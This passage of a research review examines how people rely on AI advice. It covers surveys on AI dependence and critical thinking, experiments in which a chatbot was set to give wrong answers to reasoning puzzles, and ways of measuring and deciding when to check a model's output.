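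*Passing the Buck to AI* gets closer to testing whether thinking style comes first, because the researchers recorded what people did. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 810 volunteers from 69 countries judged whether ten statements about food, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two, were facts or myths. The researchers asked them to imagine choosing statements for a leaflet on children's health.

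For each statement, participants could answer straight away or click to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who did could then open a short explanation. The researchers had generated the verdicts and explanations in advance and made sure that four of the ten verdicts were wrong. They warned participants that the AI might make mistakes.

Participants also completed most of the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which measures how people cope with the stress of deciding. Its vigilance scale, which is close to the rational style, measures how much people search for information and weigh alternatives before deciding. Its buck-passing scale measures how much they leave decisions to others, with items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". Both scales run from 0 to 12. A third scale, hypervigilance, measures rushed and anxious deciding and runs from 0 to 10.

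| Style | Opening ChatGPT's verdict | Opening its explanation | Time from opening an explanation to answering | Self-reported reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | no reliable link | no reliable link | 0.53 seconds longer per point | no reliable link |
| Buck-passing | 25% of statements for low scorers, 33% for high scorers | no reliable link | 0.40 seconds shorter per point | odds of a higher rating rise 9% per point |
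| Hypervigilance | no reliable link | no reliable link | no reliable link | no reliable link |

People who tend to leave decisions to others, a trait called buck-passing, looked at ChatGPT's verdict more often and spent less time on its explanations. Among high scorers on this trait, 20 percent said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12 percent of low scorers. People who search carefully before deciding were as likely as others to consult the AI, but spent longer on the explanations they opened.

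These differences are small. Low scorers on buck-passing opened the verdict for about 2.5 of the ten statements, and high scorers for about 3.3. Because this compares people at opposite ends of the scale, it corresponds to a correlation of only about .1. When the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinions of AI, the link weakened and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Two people one standard deviation apart in either buck-passing or vigilance would differ in reading time by about 1.2 seconds, compared with an average of 14 seconds.

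The direction of cause is clearer here than in the surveys, but not certain. Participants answered ten of the 17 style questions before the task and seven after it, so the task could have affected those seven answers. Months of using ChatGPT at home could also have affected their scores before they arrived, but this seems unlikely to explain much, since ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and a half and the questions are about long-standing habits. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be buck-passers, so the study is an experiment only in a loose sense.

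The experiment also provides little evidence about whether buck-passers followed bad advice. It recorded whether participants opened a verdict, but they almost never used the button for adopting it, perhaps because they preferred to select the answer themselves. Participants got 70 percent of the statements right on average, and accuracy did not differ significantly by decision-making style.

People's existing style therefore seems to explain part of the association in the surveys, but probably not all of it. A correlation of about .1 is far weaker than the −.40 that Wei and Wang found between AI dependence and critical thinking. The comparison is rough, because ten questions about food are a noisy measure of how much someone relies on AI in daily life, and a small preference could add up over hundreds of decisions. Correlations between two self-reports are also often inflated, because a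 person's way of answering affects both.

### Age, education and workload

A background factor can also make AI use and analytical thinking correlate when neither affects the other. If that factor is the only reason two scores are related, the correlation between them equals the product of its correlations with each score. To produce a correlation of −.40 alone, a factor such as age would need to correlate at about .63 with one score and −.63 with the other (.63 × −.63 ≈ −.40). Few background factors are related that strongly to questionnaire answers, although several weaker ones could together produce a correlation of that size.

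When Wei and Wang controlled for sex, year of study, grades, AI training and frequency of use, the link between dependence on AI and critical thinking hardly changed, going from −0.400 to −0.379. This is good evidence that those factors don't explain the link among medical students. It is weaker evidence against age and education as explanations in general, because the students all studied the same subject and most were within a couple of years of 22.

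Age and education are harder to rule out as explanations in the general population. Gerlich found that younger people depended more on AI tools and had lower critical thinking scores, and that more educated people scored higher regardless of how much they used AI. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking, which Zuin and Donadel describe as strong, could partly reflect these differences in age and education.

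A table that Gerlich published in a *Correction* (2025) suggests that education may matter a great deal. The original article had printed another table twice by mistake. In the new table, which covers a separate measure called "deep thinking activities", education accounts for about 86 percent of the variation (1,053.7 of 1,219.4). Age accounts for about 7 percent in a separate analysis. If the education figure is right, people with the same level of education barely differed on this measure, so AI use could explain little beyond what education does. But background characteristics almost never explain that much of a survey measure, so it is unclear what this one recorded. Gerlich states that the correction does not affect the article's conclusions.

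Education can also hide a negative link between AI use and careful reasoning, rather than create one, if more educated people both reason more carefully and consult AI more. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, people who had or were pursuing a graduate degree had nearly twice the odds of opening ChatGPT's verdict as those with no college education. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average also had about 1.8 times the odds of opening it as those who rated theirs above average. Knowing less about a subject is a sensible reason to ask for help, and it has little to do with decision style.

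Workload could plausibly explain the link between AI use and less analytical thinking, but these surveys leave this largely untested. A student with three deadlines may hand more work to a model and also reflect less on everything she does that month. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey named time pressure as a reason for not thinking critically. Neither Choudhuri and colleagues nor Wei and Wang took workload into account.

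Zuin and Donadel measured decision fatigue, which is mental exhaustion from making repeated decisions. Fatigue did not by itself predict how often students used unmodified output, but it changed how critical thinking was related to that use. When students asked AI to revise their own text, those who scored ten points higher on critical thinking accepted unmodified output less often if they reported low fatigue (by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale) and more often if they reported high fatigue (by a similar amount). When they asked for feedback on their writing, critical thinking predicted their use of unmodified output only if fatigue was low. These two results held up under the strictest correction for testing six tasks, but weaker results for information search and making quizzes did not.

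The reversal for tired students is odd, and one survey is not enough to establish it. Zuin and Donadel suggest that such students may deliberately save their effort when checking is not worth it. In any case, people who are disposed to think critically do not always do so. Exhaustion might explain why a survey finds less critical behaviour among AI users during exams.

### Thinking that moves from producing to checking

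People may also think as much as before but at a different point in the task. Someone who used to write a market summary herself can now ask a model to draft it and spend the time checking its figures. A questionnaire about how she gathers and organises information could show a decline in analytical thinking even though she is working just as carefully.

The survey by Lee and colleagues gives the best evidence for such a shift. Workers described shifting their effort from finding information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's solutions to their situation. In open-ended answers, 125 of the 319 participants mentioned checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met a client's requirements, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources or with what they already knew. One teacher who had asked for a picture about hand washing noticed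 that it had no soap dispensers, and changed her instructions to include them.

But people probably don't put all the effort they save into checking. Participants reported no critical thinking in 381 of the 936 examples, though some of those tasks may have needed little thought. They also judged that the work had taken less mental effort overall. Lee and colleagues had given participants examples of critical thinking with AI beforehand, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. This probably helped participants recognise when they were thinking critically, and may have made them more likely to report checking.

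Researchers can also wrongly assume that people who use AI output without editing it didn't think carefully about it. Lee and colleagues point out that such people may have thought hard before deciding that it needed no changes. Zuin and Donadel cannot detect this, because they asked students only how often they used the output without substantial revisions. One of their examples of text revision was correcting punctuation and spelling, where a student could read every correction and reasonably keep them all. It would be better to ask students what they checked before accepting the output.

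Using a model can also change how people interpret the questions in general questionnaires, such as the GDMS item on "careful thought". Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by asking separately about the thinking people do before, during and after they consult a model, and by recording that thinking in a sample of real tasks.

### What surveys can establish

The surveys make it fairly likely that people who depend heavily on AI, at least among students, describe themselves as less inclined to think critically. They also give good reason to measure dependence separately from frequency of use. But most of their questions are about coursework or tasks at work. Lee and colleagues classed 259 of the examples they collected as advice, and even these include improving a text and checking it against rules, as well as getting guidance on a decision. A student who has a model write her lab report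 may still compare flats as systematically as before.

These surveys cannot show whether AI use has reduced anyone's analytical thinking, or how well people reason without AI. A more informative survey would include people who rarely use AI and measure both AI use and analytical thinking at the start and again several months later. Researchers could then check whether heavier users' scores fell relative to those of lighter users who started with the same scores, and whether people with lower initial scores became heavier users. They would also need to record workload each time and include reasoning problems that people solve without AI.

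Even then, something that happened between measurements could affect both AI use and analytical thinking. A student who moves to a harder course might begin to use AI more and have less time to reflect. Random assignment deals with this better because it makes groups similar on average in workload, education and habits nobody thought to measure. Trials that randomly assign people to use a model and later test them without it can give much stronger evidence about lasting effects than surveys.

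## Experiments on accepting a model's answer without checking it

Researchers can test whether people check a model's answers by making some of the answers wrong without telling participants. Participants who work through a problem themselves should catch at least some of the errors, while those who copy the answer will be right or wrong along with the model. Shaw and Nave (2026) used this method in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They observed people adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender".

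### A third system beside intuition and deliberation

Psychologists often call intuition System 1 and deliberation System 2, names that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, "artificial cognition", for reasoning that a computer carries out and a person can call on. They argue that older theories assume all thinking happens inside the head, and so don't account for someone who adopts a machine's judgment.

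A person with access to a model can still solve the bat-and-ball problem by intuition or deliberation alone. She can also set up the equation, have the model solve it, and check that the two prices add up to $1.10. This is cognitive offloading, because she still directs the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, she glances at the problem, asks the model and enters whatever it answers. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which she doesn't think about the problem at all, and mixed routes, such as adopting an answer and then finding reasons for it.

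They don't think surrender is always irrational, since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on mathematics learning, uses the same distinction to explain why language models might affect people differently from calculators and spreadsheets. A calculator does a narrow step and leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can make that decision too. But people can use a model in either way, and surrender is hard to measure because an answer that someone has checked looks exactly like one that she has copied.

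### Seven puzzles with planted mistakes

In Study 1, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and typed in their answers. A randomly chosen 121 worked alone. The other 238 had a chat window beside each problem where they could consult GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as much or as little as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions chosen at random told the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. It presented both confidently, with a short explanation, so a participant who asked about the bat and ball might read an argument for the wrong answer, ten cents.

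People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Participants without AI solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Both of these last figures include problems on which people never opened the chat, so the assistant's accuracy made an even larger difference when people consulted it.

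People followed 79.8 percent of the wrong answers they received, but many of them would have made the same mistake without help. The planted error was always the tempting answer, and people working alone got 54 percent of the problems wrong. Comparing the groups gives a rough estimate of how many errors the assistant caused. Having a faulty assistant available lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, a drop of 14.3 points, although people consulted it on only 52.8 percent of those problems. If the chat window had no effect when people ignored it, the whole drop came from the problems on which they used it, where it amounts to 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 wrong answers people received, they made about 80 errors by following them, and would have avoided only about 27 of those without the assistant.

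That is still a large effect from a single chat window. It also means that when someone followed a wrong answer, the assistant probably replaced or confirmed a mistaken intuition in most cases, and displaced careful reasoning only in the smaller share where the person would have solved the problem alone.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. All participants could use the assistant on every problem except one, placed at random, which measured their accuracy without it. On that problem, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3 percent when the assistant was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. People under time pressure did much better with a correct assistant than people without a time limit did alone, although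 the first group included only people who had chosen to use the assistant.

Participants under time pressure consulted the assistant slightly less often than other participants (49.9 against 53.9 percent of problems) and followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3 against 74.6 percent), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on AI more. Across the three studies, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one about 20 percent of the time, but under time pressure they did so only 6 percent of the time. More of them rejected the assistant's answer and still got the problem wrong. Some may have run out of time, since an unanswered problem counted as an error.

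Study 3 tested whether rewards and feedback would make people check more carefully. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rest received neither money nor feedback. Rewards and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Wrong answers followed after asking |
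|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

People rejected more wrong answers but also followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2 percent, up from 87.6), which suggests that they were checking individual answers. If the feedback had simply made them distrust the assistant, they should have rejected more right answers as well. The study can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the change, because the same people received both.

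However, rewards and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong answers. Without them, accuracy was 11.7 percentage points lower with a faulty assistant than with none (30.7 against 42.4 percent). With them, it was 18.7 points lower (45.5 against 64.2 percent), because motivated people did much better alone and their accuracy had further to fall. Each participant solved only one problem without AI, so the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. Still, people did worse with a faulty assistant than without one, even when they had a financial reason to be careful and had just seen the assistant make mistakes.

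### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. In Study 1, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had asked for. The link in Study 2 was similar but weaker. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so part of the link may come from people reporting more trust because they had just relied on the assistant for seven problems without learning that it was often wrong.

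In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the assistant less and did better on problems where it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer, and the same was true in Study 2. When Shaw and Nave combined all three studies, however, a person one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had about half the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it.

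The researchers used a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the combined data, it had a somewhat larger protective effect, with the odds of following a wrong answer about 63 percent lower per standard deviation. In Study 2, it made no reliable difference to following. The link in the combined data complicates the idea of surrender, because if people who are better at solving puzzles catch more errors, some of those who missed them may have looked for a mistake and failed to find it.

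### Whether people had stopped thinking

When a participant consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave count following that answer as cognitive surrender and rejecting it in favour of the right one as offloading. Surrender made up 73.2 percent of these cases and offloading 19.7 percent. In the remaining 7.1 percent, participants rejected the assistant's answer but still got the problem wrong. The labels fit the definitions poorly. A participant who rejects the assistant's answer and solves the problem herself has not, in the end, handed over any of the work. One who verifies a right answer before using it is a clear case of offloading, but the count excludes her because it covers only wrong answers. And a participant who spends two minutes checking the assistant's explanation, misses the flaw and follows the answer counts as having surrendered.

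This third kind of participant may be fairly common, because CRT problems are harder than they look. The philosopher Neil Levy reviews the evidence in *What does the CRT measure?* (2022). In one experiment, researchers made the problems multiple-choice, removed the tempting answer and urged participants to think carefully. Participants still chose a wrong answer 27 percent of the time, and those who took longer did no better.

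Levy also argues that people can get CRT problems wrong for good reasons. The wording of a problem points towards an answer, much as a default option on a form can suggest what the employer recommends. Some people may take this as a hint from whoever wrote the question and defer to it. Levy compares them with a detective who reasons well from misleading evidence and names the wrong culprit. How many people read a puzzle this way is debatable, but the argument applies more easily to Shaw and Nave's experiments, where a usually capable assistant stated the wrong answer outright and gave reasons for it. Whether it was sensible to defer to the assistant depends on how reliable people had reason to think it was.

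Another set of experiments gives some evidence that people do weigh what a model tells them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser before answering again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the third experiment, the last discussion was about a question the participant had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. The model argued for the wrong answer, and 42 percent of people switched to it. When people saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer as correct, 17 percent switched.

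The conversation worked better than the one-line message, which suggests that people didn't simply adopt whatever the model told them. They also seemed to distinguish good arguments from bad ones on earlier questions in this experiment, when they received no feedback. After a conversation in which the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With one-line messages, they followed right answers no more often than wrong ones. However, each person received either only right answers or only wrong ones on these questions, so trust in the model may have contributed to the difference. In the first two experiments, when people discussed questions they had been very unsure about, the model was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

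A person who follows a model's wrong answer did not catch the error, but she may still have looked for it. Researchers could learn more by recording how long people spend on the model's explanation, or by asking them to justify their answer after the chat window has closed. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but their evidence for surrender comes from people's answers and how confident they were.

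### A new system or ordinary advice-taking

Some psychologists doubt that the two-system model of thinking is sound enough to extend with a third system. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that key assumptions behind such models are poorly conceived, including the idea that only deliberation can produce certain answers. He also points out that the models do not explain well how a person thinking intuitively knows when to switch to deliberation. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, go further and treat such unanswered questions as a sign that the two systems should never have been assumed.

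Like the theories it builds on, Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory has trouble explaining why people switch from one system to another. In their diagram, a sense of conflict or uncertainty causes the switch. But the experiments don't measure that sense, so it is unclear why one participant checked the assistant's answer and another did not. A language model also differs in kind from intuition and deliberation, because it is a source a person consults rather than a way she thinks. She still has to use intuition or deliberation to decide whether to believe it. On this view, someone who copies ChatGPT's answer because it sounds right is using her intuition about a source, as she might with a confident colleague.

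Psychologists have studied that kind of judgment for decades by having people make their own estimate, hear an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. If AI advice involves a distinct system, people should respond to it differently than to the same advice from a person. Shaw and Nave didn't include human advisers in their experiments, so they couldn't test this.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues assigned people to discuss questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Both had the same instructions to argue for a given answer, and the researchers called both simply "an advisor". Across all discussions, people adopted the advisor's answer 83 percent of the time when it was the model and 65 percent when it was a person. On the final question, where the advisor always disagreed with them, they adopted a wrong answer from the model 63 percent of the time and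 from a person 33 percent.

The human advisers were other volunteers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they themselves had given. The model's messages were also about four times as long. People may therefore have followed the model more because its advice sounded better. About half of those with a human adviser believed they had been talking to an AI. These people were about as likely to be persuaded as those who recognised a person (51 and 47 percent), so the belief that advice came from a machine apparently added little.

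*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck in which just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment had to guess who was advising them and could judge the arguments for themselves, which may explain why the results differed.

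For now, advice-taking explains the findings at least as well as a third system does, and with fewer assumptions. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave's view as saying that System 3 influences decisions today as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments show only that a chatbot strongly influences people's answers to puzzles when they choose to use it. The theory may still be useful for drawing attention to how widely available this advice is. People can consult a model at any hour and on almost any subject, so they can take advice on far more of their decisions than they could from friends.

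### Confidence and awareness of one's own reliance

In Study 1, people who had the assistant were 11.7 points more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0 against 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). Some of that increase was justified. The assistant was right about half the time, so people who had it solved about 51 percent of the problems, about 5 points more than people who worked alone. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, and they would have been overconfident even without the assistant. People who had seen more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, which measured confidence on each problem separately, it was nearly the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

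Confidence also affects whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline to answer. They picked details that were unlikely to appear in a language model's training data, and the model they used answered nearly all of the questions incorrectly.

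In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In the second, which used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The third experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, people got 28 percent of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100. With it, they got 10 percent right and rated their confidence at 75.9.

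Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them ask the AI somewhat less often and answer more accurately. But even when the researchers reminded them of the money before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8 percent of the questions, while people without it declined 41 percent. The result was similar when the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically.

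People can't work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether AI displaces reasoning. They do show people losing the sense that they don't know something. That sense often leads people to gather more information or delay a decision.

It is less clear whether the extra confidence lasts. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who planned an event with AI help became more confident in that plan but not in other plans. In the experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, however, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed and stayed higher after the AI was gone. The results may differ because people can imitate an AI's confidence when it states how sure it is, but neither study tested that explanation.

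People may also misjudge how much they rely on a model. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 Chinese undergraduates answer 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. Each student gave a first answer and then a final one. In between, two thirds of them discussed the question with ChatGPT, and half of these also had to answer questions prompting reflection. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the questions, without any planted errors. When it was wrong, students who used it without the reflection questions ended up with its answer 62.4 percent of the time. Their final confidence was 7.7 points higher than that of students who worked alone.

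Ren also asked these students after each question how much ChatGPT had influenced them. Their ratings correlated only weakly (.24) with whether their final answer matched ChatGPT's, and Ren concludes that they tended to underestimate their reliance. But a student who had already chosen the same answer as ChatGPT could match it and correctly report no influence. Ren's method also compares standardised scores, which show how students rank relative to one another, so it can't show that the students as a group underestimated their reliance.

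Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. If students agreed with ChatGPT on 59 percent of all questions, as Ren reports, and with 62.4 percent of its wrong answers, they could have answered at most about 51 percent correctly, but Ren gives their accuracy as 72.4 percent. The study suggests that people also accept errors that a model makes by itself, but its exact percentages need confirmation.

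Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate how often the model had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model had given some participants wrong answers to all of the first four questions. In this group, those who learned the correct answers as they went along gave a rating of 5.6, while those who didn't gave a rating of 4.0, only one point above the rating for a model that had been right on all four.

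### From puzzles to real decisions

Unlike most decisions, CRT problems have one correct answer that a person can verify in a minute. The woman with the job offer can't look up whether she should take it. She also has information that the model lacks, such as how she felt in the interview, and she cares far more about the result than participants care about a CRT problem. These differences might make her more careful than they were. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they studied one kind of reasoning in a controlled setting over a single session, and they call for tests with everyday and moral decisions.

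The rate of planted errors was also unrealistic. An assistant that gets half of all simple puzzles wrong is far worse than the models people use now, and participants had little reason to expect so many errors. Study 1's figures imply that having the assistant would have improved people's average accuracy if it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Planting errors is a good way to find out whether people catch them, but it doesn't measure how often a model will mislead someone in practice. Current models still make mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three leading models, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

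Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their trust in a model only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model persuaded people on the next question 89 percent of the time after four wrong answers in a row, and 90 percent of the time after four right ones. People had felt very unsure about these questions, and they are also likely to ask for advice when they feel unsure. Feedback is probably worse for real decisions than for the puzzles, because someone who follows a model's advice about a career or a relationship may wait years to find out how it turned out, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

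A more realistic experiment could plant errors that people could recognise in a model's advice about their own decisions. Participants choosing between two flats or two jobs could give the model their documents, and the researchers could have it misstate a fact in them, such as the notice period in a contract. The researchers could then record whether participants noticed the error, whether it changed their choice, and whether those who missed it had opened the contract.

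## When reliance on a model becomes overreliance

Outside the laboratory, models are usually right, and people who checked every answer would lose much of the time the model saves them. Whether someone relies on a model too much depends on how often it is right on questions like theirs, how well they would do alone, and how serious a mistake would be.

### Four outcomes of advice

A model's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it.

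| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| Model is wrong | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the model. A lawyer who distrusts language models can still overrely on one when she is short of time. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

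Underreliance attracts less attention than overreliance but can be just as common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to fix a wrong answer by following correct advice. When their initial answer was right, wrong advice misled them only 1.7 percent of the time.

Some researchers use a stricter measure of reliance, which requires knowing a person's answer before seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases in which the two answers already matched. If someone has worked out that the ball costs five cents and the model then gives the same answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Shaw and Nave did not collect people's initial answers, so their figures for following advice include such cases.

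### The discernment gap

A person can follow a model's advice most of the time without overrelying on it. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions. A person who rejects ten of its answers at random will, on average, reject nine right answers and only one wrong one. She would do better to accept every answer, although *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes that as mere compliance because it involves no judgment about which advice is right.

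A better measure of judgment is the share of right advice a person follows minus the share of wrong advice they follow. This discernment gap is zero for someone who follows everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss, and 100 points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, the control group followed 87.6% of right advice and 80.0% of wrong advice, a gap of about 8 points that was not statistically significant. With rewards and feedback, participants followed 92.2% of right advice and 57.7% of wrong advice, a gap of about 35 points.

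The gap also shows when a design change has only made people follow more advice, right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plain AI recommendation with a richer display that broke the advice down by type of data and explained it. With the richer display, people followed more of the right advice (77.4 percent, up from 67.8) but also more of the wrong advice (64.6 percent, up from 56.2), so the gap barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. The overall share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent only because the AI was right three quarters of the time. If it had been right a quarter of the time, the same behaviour would have lowered that share from 49.8 to 45.9 percent.

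Interventions against overreliance can make people more sceptical of a model without making them better at judging when to rely on it. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which three interventions reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

Decisions can improve even when the gap between how often people accept right and wrong advice shrinks. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looked at cases that physicians answered first alone and then with a model. When the model's answer had a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without one. But physicians who had been right gave in to wrong advice 65 percent of the time with a citation, compared with 8 percent without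 one. Citations therefore seem to have made physicians worse at telling right advice from wrong, although the cited answers may have differed in other ways. Across all cases, changes for the better still outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one.

### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

The four outcomes depend on whether the advice was right, which people usually don't know when they decide. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads researchers into contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet most of their lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

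Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 70 of them. She can't tell which 70, so she follows the model on 70 chosen at random. On average, she gets 58 right: 49 by following the model and 9 by trusting herself. Of her 42 mistakes, 21 are cases of overreliance and 21 are cases of underreliance. If she had followed the model every time, she would have got 70 right, even though her cases of overreliance would have risen to 30.

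If there had been clear signs of which answers were wrong, she could have got all 100 right while still following the model 70 times. Guo and colleagues use "reliance loss" for the accuracy people lose by following the model too often or too rarely. They use "discrimination loss" for the accuracy people lose by following it in the wrong cases when they had the information to choose better. Telling people how accurate the model is can reduce reliance loss, while discrimination loss calls for more careful reading or clearer information.

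Biswas (2026) makes a similar point in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, using a simulated user who knows exactly how reliable a model is. The model is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent, and accepting its answers is the user's best option. The user still has an overreliance score of 0.15, with each partly right answer counted as half an error (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). Even a sensible policy therefore leads to some overreliance.

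### How accurate a model has to be

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people's accuracy was 45.8 percent alone, 71.0 percent when the assistant was right, and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. If a model is right with probability p, the expected accuracy of people who have it is 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p). Setting this equal to 45.8 gives 39.5p = 14.3, so the break-even point is a model that is right about 36 percent of the time. Above that point, people are expected to do better with the model than without it.

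| How often the model is right | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model, used as in Study 1 | Accuracy if people followed every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 45.8% | 61.1% | 75% |
| 95% | 45.8% | 69.0% | 95% |

These participants left the chat window closed on almost half of the problems, so with a model that is right 95 percent of the time, they would have lost far more by ignoring it than by believing it too readily.

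The calculation assumes that people consult the model and follow its advice at the same rates regardless of its accuracy. That is plausible for one session without feedback, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their trust only when they learned the correct answers. Over months of use, people would probably notice a very bad model and rely more on a very good one. If they asked about every problem and followed every answer, their accuracy would be p, and the break-even point would rise to 45.8 percent.

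It also varies with how well people do alone. The same calculation for Study 3 gives about 31 percent for the control group and 53 percent for the group with rewards and feedback. The second group solved many more problems unaided, so a model had to be better to be worth using. Both figures are rough because each participant attempted only one problem without the assistant.

### When a check is worth its cost

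Even when a model helps on average, some of its answers deserve a check. A simple rule is to check when

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks a model whether she would have to repay her signing bonus if she left within a year, and the answer is no. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the answer is wrong, and an 80 percent chance that she would catch an error by reading the contract. A mistake would cost her $2,000. Checking is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $80, and if it takes fifteen minutes, which she values at $10, she should read the contract. Checking would not be worthwhile if the model were wrong on fewer than about one such question in 160.

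*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking may limit companies' use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Someone can quickly verify a figure a model copied from a form, but checking a judgment can take nearly as long as making it. A person may then have to choose between trusting the model and doing the work herself.

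The rule also assumes that checking never makes a right answer wrong. Suppose someone receives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and her checks catch 40 of those. If she mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the 950 right answers, she loses about 48 of them and ends up worse off than if she had checked nothing. Reading the relevant clause of a contract carries little risk of this, a good deal less than having vague second thoughts about a correct answer.

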